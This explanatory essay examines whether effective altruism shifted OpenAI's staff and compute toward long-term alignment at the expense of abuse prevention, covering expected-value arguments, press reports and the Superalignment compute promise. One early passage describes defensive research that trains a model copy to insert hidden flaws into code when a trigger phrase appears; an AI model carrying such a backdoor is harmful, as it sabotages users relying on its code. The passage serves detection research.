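# Effective altruism and how AI companies divide staff and computing between long-term alignment and present abuse

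## The dispute and the terms it depends on

Companies that build large AI systems employ two kinds of safety staff. Some study how to keep future systems, perhaps far more capable than any human, under human control. Others find and stop customers who use today's products for fraud, harassment or political manipulation. In November 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that some employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, blamed effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with human extinction, for a shortage of resources to fight present abuse. Researchers on the long-term side later said that their own work had lacked resources. The companies say that they do both kinds of work. Both complaints could be true, since a company that puts its products first could leave both groups without enough resources.

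### What the two groups do all day

Alignment is research and training meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they preferred. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever argued that this method will fail for systems much smarter than humans, because people will no longer be able to judge the answers. OpenAI used the name "superalignment" both for solving that problem and for the team it set up to do so. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a great deal of hardware. To get there, it would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and for its traces inside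 the model, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

A researcher on that last task does work that customers never see. The researcher might train a copy of a model to insert a flaw into the code it writes whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Colleagues who do not know the phrase then run their detection method on the copy. The researcher counts how often the method catches the flaw, changes the training to make the flaw harder to find, and starts another run.

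Abuse prevention, which companies often call "trust and safety", starts from how customers use a product. OpenAI's job advertisement *Technical Abuse Investigator* describes the work as detecting, investigating and disrupting malicious use of the company's platform. A version on the job board of Khosla Ventures, an investor in OpenAI, adds that the work includes on-call shifts outside normal hours, urgent cases that existing tools have missed, and exposure to sexual and violent material. Another copy, on the jobs site Teal, lists ten years' experience of tracking malicious groups as a qualification and research across the open internet as one of the duties.

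A safety classifier is a model that reads requests or answers and flags those that break the rules. Suppose one flags an account on OpenAI's developer platform, the paid interface through which outside programmers build products on the company's models. The account has produced several hundred messages from a fictitious investment adviser. The investigator looks for other accounts with the same payment card or phrasing, searches the web for the sites where the messages ended up, and bans the whole cluster. Turning what the accounts had in common into a signal that software can look for next time takes longer. The company may later describe the case in a threat report, which it publishes to describe malicious users it has found and banned.

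The jobs overlap more than the examples suggest. The same investigations team has advertised for an *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*, though AI that speeds up the building of more capable AI is usually considered an alignment concern. Sorting employees by team name will therefore misclassify some of them.

### Compute and staff, and who hands them out

Both groups need staff and compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, study and run AI models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a conference that there would not be enough compute in the world to satisfy demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. When an image generator became unexpectedly popular in March 2025, OpenAI took chips from research to keep the product running, a choice that Brockman called "sacrificing the future for the present"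 in remarks printed in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. He was speaking of research in general, but the episode shows that an alignment team competes for chips with paying customers and the researchers who build the next model, as well as with the people who pursue fraudsters.

The shortage probably affects the two groups differently. Alignment experiments can require large training runs on the newest models. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to outside alignment researchers, it said that some alignment work depends on access to frontier models and significant compute. Abuse prevention also uses compute, because a classifier has to run on every request it screens, but investigations take hours of human attention that computing cannot fully replace.

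Executives decide how to divide staff and computing. Fortune (2024), relying on about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, so a team may not keep its share from one quarter to the next. The board can dismiss the chief executive but does not ordinarily allocate chips. Staffing also depends on what workers want, because managers decide how many posts to open but applicants decide which to apply for. A movement that persuaded talented engineers to care about extinction could therefore shift a company's workforce toward long-term alignment even if no executive shared its views.

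### Effective altruism and its three tests

Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British charity, coined the term "effective altruism" in December 2011. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) gives the Centre's definition as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the result. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the seventeen, insists that this describes a project and does not oblige anyone to give up a particular amount. In his stricter definition, doing good means, as a first approximation, promoting wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

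The definition does not mention AI. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, lists malaria nets, factory farming and pandemics alongside AI alignment, and says people inspired by the movement helped start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. So "effective altruism" can refer to a method, or to a set of people who have used the method and reached particular conclusions. A claim that effective altruism distorted a company's priorities could be true of the people but not of the method. The largest funder associated with the movement is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

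Effective altruists choose among problems by asking how large, tractable and neglected each one is. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, defines these as quantities in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Scale is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Tractability, or "solvability", is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase that one more person or dollar represents. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate units and gives the good that one more person or dollar does. Neglectedness can strongly affect the result, because one more person enlarges a field of 100 people by 1% but a field of 10,000 by only 0.01%.

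Alignment scores well on scale if one takes extinction seriously, and fairly well on neglect, since *Effective altruism in depth* counts only a few thousand researchers. Its tractability is more doubtful, though 80,000 Hours concedes that tractability is typically the hardest of the three to score. Abuse prevention has the advantage on tractability because an investigator can see whether a fraud ring has stopped. To judge neglect, 80,000 Hours recommends asking whether markets or governments would solve the problem anyway. Fraud drives away an AI company's customers and damages its reputation, so an effective altruist might expect the company to pay for its own investigators. An employee looking at a queue of unopened cases could reply that the company plainly has not paid, and then the same test would favour abuse prevention.

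### Expected value, with invented numbers

The three tests rest on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Gamblers and insurers used it for centuries before 2011, so Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) is unfair to list it among the movement's "invented variables". Karen Hao makes a better complaint in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, that the numbers MacAskill once put into such a calculation were arbitrary.

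Suppose a company can fund only one of two proposals. The abuse team's proposal would certainly prevent harm as bad as 100 deaths. (Putting fraud and death on one scale is already contestable.) The alignment team's proposal would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000 lives in expectation. By this measure the alignment proposal does eighty times as much good, although it will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

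Now change the probability, and then change who counts.

| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting the 8 billion now alive | Expected lives saved, counting 100 trillion future people | Abuse prevention, for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 100 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0008 | 10 | 100 |

The two proposals tie if the money spent on alignment reduces the chance of extinction by one in 80 million, counting only people now alive, or by about one in a trillion, counting the future people as well. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, and two careful people could easily disagree about whether the real reduction is above or below either threshold. The comparison depends on how much the money changes the chance of catastrophe, which is easy to confuse with the overall chance. Someone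 who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% may still believe that one more alignment researcher wouldn't change it.

The argument gets its force from the number of future people. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He calculates that if the Earth can support at least 10^16 future lives, cutting that risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

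In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate how much good it does to spend money on preventing an AI catastrophe. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. With only 10^14 future people, each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 of malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. They also show that the result reverses if the chance of catastrophe and the share of it averted are both 0.001%. With the same future population, $100 then saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the nets save. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination unreasonable, but acknowledge that this is contentious. They have survey estimates for the chance of catastrophe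 but only judgment for the share that spending would avert, which is the number a company most needs when dividing its budget.

Some people accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a choice between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Greaves and MacAskill regard this objection as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, though they tentatively conclude that the argument survives.

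The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in a paper for which Riley Harris has written a *Summary*. If every century is as dangerous as this one, humanity's expected future is short even if it survives this century. In one model, described in a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r, where v is the value of a single century and r the risk in each. At a risk of 20% per century, even removing this century's danger completely is worth only five centuries' value. Greater danger thus weakens the case for prevention, contrary to what most people expect. The objection is much less persuasive to anyone who thinks the danger will fall sharply after the next few decades.

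### The sequence of events, and the kinds of evidence

Sam Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff launched the rival company Anthropic. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao attributes the split partly to a disagreement with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI might devastate civilisation. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, with a four-year deadline, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured to date. OpenAI said the team would add to the company's existing work on misuse, disinformation and bias.

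On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Many observers blamed effective altruism for the dismissal, although Semafor noted that OpenAI had denied two months earlier that any of its board members were effective altruists. Fortune (2024) recounts that Sutskever left in May 2024 to found his own company. Leike resigned that month too, and OpenAI closed the Superalignment team less than a year into its planned four years.

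People on each side of the dispute rely on evidence of uneven quality. Anonymous interviewees, such as those in Fortune's account of Superalignment's compute, may have watched the decisions being made, but readers cannot check who they are or what they wanted for their own teams. People who publish resignation statements give their names and often risk something by doing so, but someone who has just lost an argument is not a neutral witness to it. Company statements are much better evidence of what a company promised than of what it did. Witnesses who testify under oath commit a crime if they lie, but they mostly answer only the questions they are asked. Publications, meaning research papers on the alignment side and threat reports on the abuse side, are the easiest evidence to count, but the counts are easy to misread because publishing is part of a researcher's job, while an abuse investigator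 who describes a detection method in detail helps fraudsters avoid it.

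## The case that effective altruism drew resources away from abuse prevention

McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* that some OpenAI employees blamed effective altruism for the company's weak defence against abuse. The article appeared five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The complaints covered fraud, developers' misuse of OpenAI's models, and the American election due in November 2024. OpenAI had hired few investigators, and few employees were monitoring its developer platform, which had more than two million users. The company responded that effective altruism was not one of its values.

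An OpenAI employee who reviews flagged accounts could accept everything effective altruists believe about extinction and still reasonably think that the next few vacancies should have gone to abuse prevention. Academics and rival companies can study alignment on their own models, but only OpenAI can read what its customers ask its models to do. If the company does not look for a fraud ring in its own traffic, probably nobody else will find it there. Some abuse work also has fixed deadlines, such as elections. Hiring an alignment researcher a year late loses a year of research, but an election investigator who arrives in December 2024 has missed the election altogether.

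The charge consists of three claims: that OpenAI gave abuse prevention much less than it gave alignment, or much less than the work needed; that people were harmed as a result; and that effective altruism was the reason. A company might neglect abuse prevention because investigators bring in no revenue, in which case the shortage and the harm would be real but effective altruism would not be the cause. Or a small abuse team might do well with good software, so that little harm results. The reporting from 2023 supports the claim of a shortage fairly well. It contains little evidence of harm, and its evidence about effective altruism consists mostly of the opinions of unnamed employees.

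### OpenAI's abuse staff in 2023

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, left the post in July 2023 after a year and a half. He had led similar teams at Facebook and Airbnb. According to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI’s trust and safety head steps down*, he moved to an advisory role and explained on LinkedIn that he had to choose between his young children and a "super intense job". He cited family rather than resources, though a larger team might have made the job less intense. OpenAI announced Superalignment the same month and promised it a fifth of the company's compute, and the timing makes the charge look more persuasive than either event does alone.

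OpenAI spent months looking for a successor to lead the team that was supposed to stop its models, and the products built on them, from producing disinformation and hate speech. In December, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* that the company appeared to have quietly dropped the search in the weeks after Altman's return. The team had no leader at a time when worry about election disinformation was growing.

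Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), a short notice about the same story, lists the groups that would replace the old division. Safety Systems worked on the safe deployment of OpenAI's models, Preparedness assessed the risks of the most capable models, and the third group was Superalignment. Only Safety Systems has an obvious connection with a customer running an investment scam. The list could be cited as evidence that long-term concerns were taking over the abuse budget, but OpenAI had set up Superalignment five months earlier, so that team can hardly have been a literal replacement for Willner's. The list also doesn't show how many investigators each group had. If all of Willner's staff moved to Safety Systems and kept their jobs, abuse prevention lost its leader and its team name but kept the same number of investigators.

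For *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an article in the Atlantic, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*. They reported that managers moved some of the already small trust-and-safety staff from other kinds of abuse to one pressing problem. Some employees struggled with their mental health under the strain. People learned that colleagues had lost their jobs when the names vanished from Slack, the company's messaging service. Safety teams had also struggled to build a function to automatically ban users who repeatedly abused ChatGPT.

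The lack of an automatic ban probably mattered as much as the lack of staff. Without one, an employee has to notice an account that keeps breaking the rules, read its history and close it, and the user can open another that afternoon. Moving staff between problems makes this worse in a way that outsiders cannot see. If six investigators work in pairs on scams, harassment and political manipulation, and a wave of scams pulls in the other four, the scam figures may improve while nobody watches for harassment and manipulation or collects figures on them.

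Ten interviews at a secretive company are respectable evidence that the team was small and under strain. Hao's later reporting was much more extensive. *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with Hao, cites *Empire of AI*'s count of 300 interviews with about 260 people, 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. In the interview, Hao also described people who did a kind of abuse prevention but were not on any OpenAI team. OpenAI contracted the firm Sama to help build a content filter, and Sama's workers in Kenya read and sorted violent and sexual text so that software could learn to recognise it. Mophat Okinyi, who worked on the sexual material, had a quota of 15,000 items a month, or about 42 seconds per item over 22 eight-hour days.

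Hao contrasted the pay for this work, about $2 an hour, with the million-dollar packages that OpenAI gives its researchers. The gap suggests that the company placed a low value on at least one part of abuse prevention. It does not favour alignment in particular, because the well-paid researchers include those who build the products. Hao attributes the gap to a hierarchy in which AI companies regard some people as superior to others, and does not blame effective altruism for it. She also compares the workers' distress with that of content moderators in the era of social media. Social media companies were sending moderation to low-paid contractors long before superalignment became a concern at OpenAI.

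OpenAI was short of people to fight abuse in 2023, but it is much harder to establish whether it was shorter of them than of alignment researchers. The figure of two million users doesn't settle the question, because even a hundred investigators would have had 20,000 users each, and no company tries to watch its customers one by one. Classifiers do most of the screening, and investigators handle what the classifiers miss. A fair comparison would need the number of people and the amount of compute on each side, counted on the same date. The alignment researchers later disputed that they had received what OpenAI promised them. Staffing for abuse work has also changed since 2023, and a member of OpenAI's investigations team has described specialists in child safety, scams, terrorism and election interference.

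### From a shortage to harm

To prove that the shortage hurt people, someone would have to show that OpenAI missed abuse or was slow to stop it, that another investigator or a better tool would probably have caught it, and that catching it would have prevented the harm rather than sending the fraudster to a competitor's model or back to writing his own messages. The complaints of 2023 are mainly about capacity, which is relevant to the second point but leaves the other two open.

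Hao told Hendrix that ChatGPT suddenly had 100 million users, some of whom abused it. The lack of an automatic ban comes closest to linking the shortage of resources to harm, because OpenAI could already have identified the users involved. If a user who had been caught four times was free to try a fifth, more resources would plausibly have prevented some abuse. It is unclear how much damage such users did, and some of the misuse was probably minor, such as teenagers trying to make the chatbot swear.

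Employees made their complaint about the election a year before the vote, so it was a forecast. What happened in 2024 belongs with the evidence on actual harms. It was still reasonable to worry in advance, because staffing for prevention should reflect possible harms as well as past ones.

All evidence of this kind is hard to interpret because a company with few investigators will discover little abuse, and its records will then make the problem look small. Executives who read those records may conclude that the team is large enough, while the investigators, who know what they have not had time to examine, will conclude that it is too small. Neither group can prove its view from the cases on file, which outsiders could not see in 2023.

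### How a movement might shape a company's budget

The academic critics of effective altruism are mostly concerned with influence that doesn't depend on an executive's orders. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a point similar to the employees' complaint. They observed that the large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the trust-and-safety teams that dealt with existing systems. Their main argument was that the field's technical agenda is too narrow, because a system's danger depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on the model. Abuse investigators study those people and institutions when they trace where a fraudster's messages ended up.

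The editorial describes two things happening together. To show that resources were diverted, the argument also needs to explain how a philanthropic movement gains a say in what companies count as safety. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives the most detailed explanation. It studies an "epistemic community", a group of people who share moral convictions and standards for what counts as knowledge, and traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. It examines four ways the ideas spread: online community-building (including careers advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

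A hypothetical physics student reads on a forum that AI may be the most important problem of the century, and a careers adviser suggests she work on alignment. She wins a prize in an essay competition on detecting deception in models, turns the essay into a paper and gets an interview at a laboratory, where the interviewer has read the same forum for years. Nobody has told her that fraud is unimportant, but she has never met anyone who investigates it. By the time she sits on a hiring committee herself, she can see the gaps in alignment work but not those in fraud investigation.

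Some steps in this argument are well documented. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao recounts that online forums encouraged adherents to work at the major AI companies, especially those that seemed to need more watchdogs, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Hao also writes that the growing community replenished OpenAI's safety staff after Anthropic's founders left. The abstract for Ahmed's talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, claims more broadly that members of the community have spread through industry, academia and policy organisations, and so have continued input into debates about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of research conduct, reports that Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture.

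Monoculture matters for a budget because it can narrow what counts as "safety". On a plain reading, the word covers any work that prevents harm from AI, including banning fraudsters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the "Safety Conception" and argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field tend to talk, partly because they describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. The early research agenda also suggests a narrower meaning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which describes the field's course as heavily influenced by effective altruism, lists the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that turned philosophical worries into a technical programme. They are negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scoring well without doing what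 its designers wanted), oversight that still works as systems become more capable, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change.

All five headings concern a system that behaves badly, but in a typical fraud case the system does what a dishonest user intends. A company that built its safety department around those headings could double the department's size, and truthfully say it had doubled its investment in safety, without hiring anyone to look for scams.

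This mechanism is plausible and fits what the employees complained of, but its last step is the least examined. Ahmed and colleagues observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, which reveal more about how a community forms its beliefs than about how OpenAI's executives divided up posts. The movement drew resources away from abuse prevention only if more would have gone there without it. Suppose OpenAI had thirty alignment researchers. Without effective altruism, the company might have spent the money on thirty abuse investigators, which would support the charge. It might equally have hired thirty more engineers to improve ChatGPT, or thirty alignment researchers with no ties to the movement, and in either case abuse prevention would have gained nothing.

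Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The name is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies descend in part from twentieth-century eugenics and inspired the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. They point out that a system meant to do everything has no defined use for engineers to test it against, and they would prefer that companies build systems with a clear and limited purpose.

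If Gebru and Torres are right, moving twenty posts from alignment to abuse would do little to fix a mistaken project. Hao gives them some support in *Gods and Demons*, where she notes that code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which both helped make OpenAI's products successful, began as safety projects. People worried about extinction may therefore have helped create the abuse problem, as well as competing with those who had to deal with it. But this argument concerns why companies build what they build, and two companies with the same ideology and ambition could still employ very different numbers of investigators.

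### Commercial pressure as the rival explanation

Hao's own account of OpenAI in 2023 is hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruists deprived the abuse team of resources. She told Hendrix that ChatGPT's success deepened a split between two groups of employees. One wanted to launch more products while OpenAI was the hottest startup in Silicon Valley. The other, preoccupied with existential risk, saw users doing unexpected and sometimes abusive things with ChatGPT and took this as proof that AI was dangerous and the company should slow down. Altman and Brockman sided with the first group and Sutskever with the second.

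By this account, the employees most worried about extinction treated present abuse as evidence for their case. If they had got their way, OpenAI would have released products more slowly, and the abuse team would have had fewer new products to police. The Atlantic article similarly reports that when GPT-4 launched in March 2023, many members of the alignment team, including a growing number who feared existential risk, were uncomfortable with how fast the company had put the model into its products and thought their own safety work was insufficient. The product side wanted to build on ChatGPT's momentum. The people hurrying to launch are a more obvious cause of any shortage of investigators than those asking them to wait.

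A defender of the charge can reply that the fearful group may have wanted fewer launches without wanting more investigators. It may have used abuse as an argument without being willing to give up a single alignment position to prevent it. Hao's account does not rule this out, but the employees' complaint then needs evidence about choices between alignment and investigator positions, rather than evidence about outlook.

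According to The Information, OpenAI gave up looking for a new head of trust and safety in the weeks after Altman's reinstatement. The timing also makes it odd to blame effective altruists for that decision, because Altman had by then defeated the board that many observers associated with them, and the company's commercial side was stronger than ever. This argument does not apply to the trust and safety team's small size, which dated from a time when the two sides were more evenly matched.

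The timing of the employees' complaint also matters. The Journal's article appeared on 22 November 2023, just after nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign in support of Altman. An employee risked nothing by blaming effective altruism that week, and may have seen it as loyalty. Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* described a growing backlash at that time and called it the movement's second major crisis in a year, after the downfall of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its leading figures. Hao, speaking on the day the Journal's article came out, said that there had been many leaks to the press and that it was really unclear who was driving the resulting stories. The complaint could still be true. People usually know when they lack staff, but they are less reliable on the reasons, because they see the budget they receive and not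 the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI's denial settles little about effective altruism's influence, because a company can leave the movement off its list of values and still employ many people who have absorbed its priorities. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that many people in the technology industry dropped the label after Bankman-Fried's fall, but the movement's social networks, values and vocabulary persisted. OpenAI's reply also does not answer the complaint about investigators, which would have required a number.

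The Journal's other example came from Google, where McMillan and Seetharaman described a split over effective altruism between the staff of Google Brain and those of DeepMind, two AI laboratories that the company merged in April 2023. This shows that the quarrel was not limited to OpenAI or the personalities on its board. In principle, comparing the two laboratories could test whether the movement's influence reduces work on abuse. They had the same owner and much the same commercial interests before the merger, so if it does, the laboratory with more of that influence should have done less of that work. A difference in outlook between two groups of researchers does not show that it did. Even a careful count of each laboratory's work on abuse would be difficult to interpret, because much of Google's work against fraud and manipulation takes place in its product divisions.

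### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears

In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that replies to them, notes that a week later the Washington Post quoted critics who accused believers in AI catastrophe of obsessing over one kind of disaster to the exclusion of many others. These critics argue that attention is scarce and that the risk of extinction takes up too much of it. If that were true of people in general, it would probably be true of the people who run AI companies, and the employees' complaint would be more credible.

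*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges this argument, part of which holds that talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it, and that this hype draws attention away from the harms AI already does. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment, and probably for much of the talk about extinction. Even if the talk did raise investment, people would not necessarily neglect present harms as a result. The article concedes that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could certainly distract from those harms, but questions whether talk of extinction made these executives prominent. It also notes that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

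Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

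Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If people had a fixed amount of attention, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings among people who had read the extinction headlines. The numbers in brackets are p-values, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted them because they ran many tests. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

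| What participants rated about immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

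Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically convincing. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in May, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the only sign of distraction in the data. The June study repeated the question with a larger sample and asked participants to rate several statements about each kind of risk instead of one, and the fall did not reappear. A rough calculation from the June figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Reading about extinction may make present harms seem less serious to people, but only slightly. In every group, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

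Hoes and Gilardi thus have good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one danger at a time. That evidence applies poorly to a company's budget, mainly because participants can raise one rating without lowering another. A participant who reads something alarming can raise extinction from 4 to 6 and leave fraud at 8, but an executive with one vacancy must choose which team gets it. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes by impact, which forces a choice and so is closer to budgeting, but the tests they report for distraction use the ratings.

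The participants also differ from the effective altruists at an AI company. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, whereas those effective altruists may have spent years among friends and colleagues who share their priorities. An average over thousands of members of the public can also stay the same while a few dozen people, some of them on hiring committees, change their minds completely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, makes about the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' funding, expertise and agendas. It discusses them alongside the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

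Effective altruists could stop funding work against fraud while still caring about the problem. Someone who considered fraud both likelier and more urgent than extinction could still give the vacancy to alignment under the neglectedness test if they expected OpenAI to pay for fraud investigators anyway.

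## The case that alignment was the work left short

An effective altruist who leaves fraud to OpenAI's own budget assumes that the company has selfish reasons to fight it. It has some, notably that fraudsters pay with stolen cards. Research on controlling systems that do not yet exist, by contrast, earns nothing today, and competitors can read the results for free. Leike and Sutskever wanted competitors to read them, and OpenAI said when it announced Superalignment that it would share the results broadly and that making other companies' models safe was an important part of the work. Such research is what economists call a public good, because it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and companies usually supply too little of a public good. On this argument, a company that wants to do more good than its profits require should put the extra effort into alignment.

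Many victims of abuse, however, have never been OpenAI's customers. Suppose an investigator who costs $300,000 a year would stop a ring of paying subscribers from taking $2 million from pensioners. None of the pensioners has an OpenAI account, and few will ever learn that a chatbot wrote the letters they received. If OpenAI expects to lose $50,000 from the fraud, mostly because a journalist might trace the letters, then hiring the investigator costs the company $250,000 more than it saves, although it would spare the pensioners $2 million. Political manipulation affects the company's finances even less, because it harms voters and nobody can say how much each of them lost.

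OpenAI thus has a strong commercial motive to stop customers from cheating it, but a weak one to stop them from cheating other people. The employees who complained in 2023 were worried about fraud and an election, so applying the neglectedness test does not automatically mean that their vacancy should go to alignment.

Someone who favours alignment can answer that even more of its benefits go to outsiders, most of whom are not yet alive. This is true of Superalignment's work but less true of alignment in general, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. OpenAI would probably have paid for reinforcement learning from human feedback whatever its staff believed about extinction. The argument that alignment is neglected is strongest for research on systems that nobody can sell yet. OpenAI publicly promised resources to that research in July 2023, and what happened to the promise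 is the main evidence that alignment was the work left short.

### The promise of a fifth

OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the alignment of superintelligence. Leike wrote on Twitter that a fifth of the company's compute was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

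Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described some of the history behind the announcement in an April 2026 New Yorker article about Altman. The newsletter writer thezvi reproduces several passages in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz wrote that in the spring of 2023 Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and began to argue for an in-house team. They estimated that the promised compute could be worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

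Leike's remark complicates the argument from neglect. A company may gain nothing from solving superintelligence alignment, but it can gain a good deal from promising to try, because researchers who might have left for a rival decide to stay. It gets that benefit when it announces the effort and pays for the compute later, if at all. Altman's change of mind about the prize may also have mattered, because money in an endowed fund is hard to take back, whereas an in-house team has to ask for chips every quarter.

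The sentence about the 20% left a lot open, including who would receive the compute. In the announcement's subheading, OpenAI mentioned the new team and then dedicated the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. In the text below it, OpenAI dedicated the compute to solving the problem, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said that many other teams would contribute, so the pledge could also reasonably be read as covering those teams' work.

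Journalists also disagreed from the start about how much compute OpenAI had promised. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would take up a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* more cautiously described 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that day. The difference is large for a company that adds chips quickly. Even "secured" is unclear, since it could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those it had contracted to receive later.

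### What the team received

Ten months later the Superalignment team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, relied on six people familiar with the team's work. All six said that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget.

OpenAI's researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings. Executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

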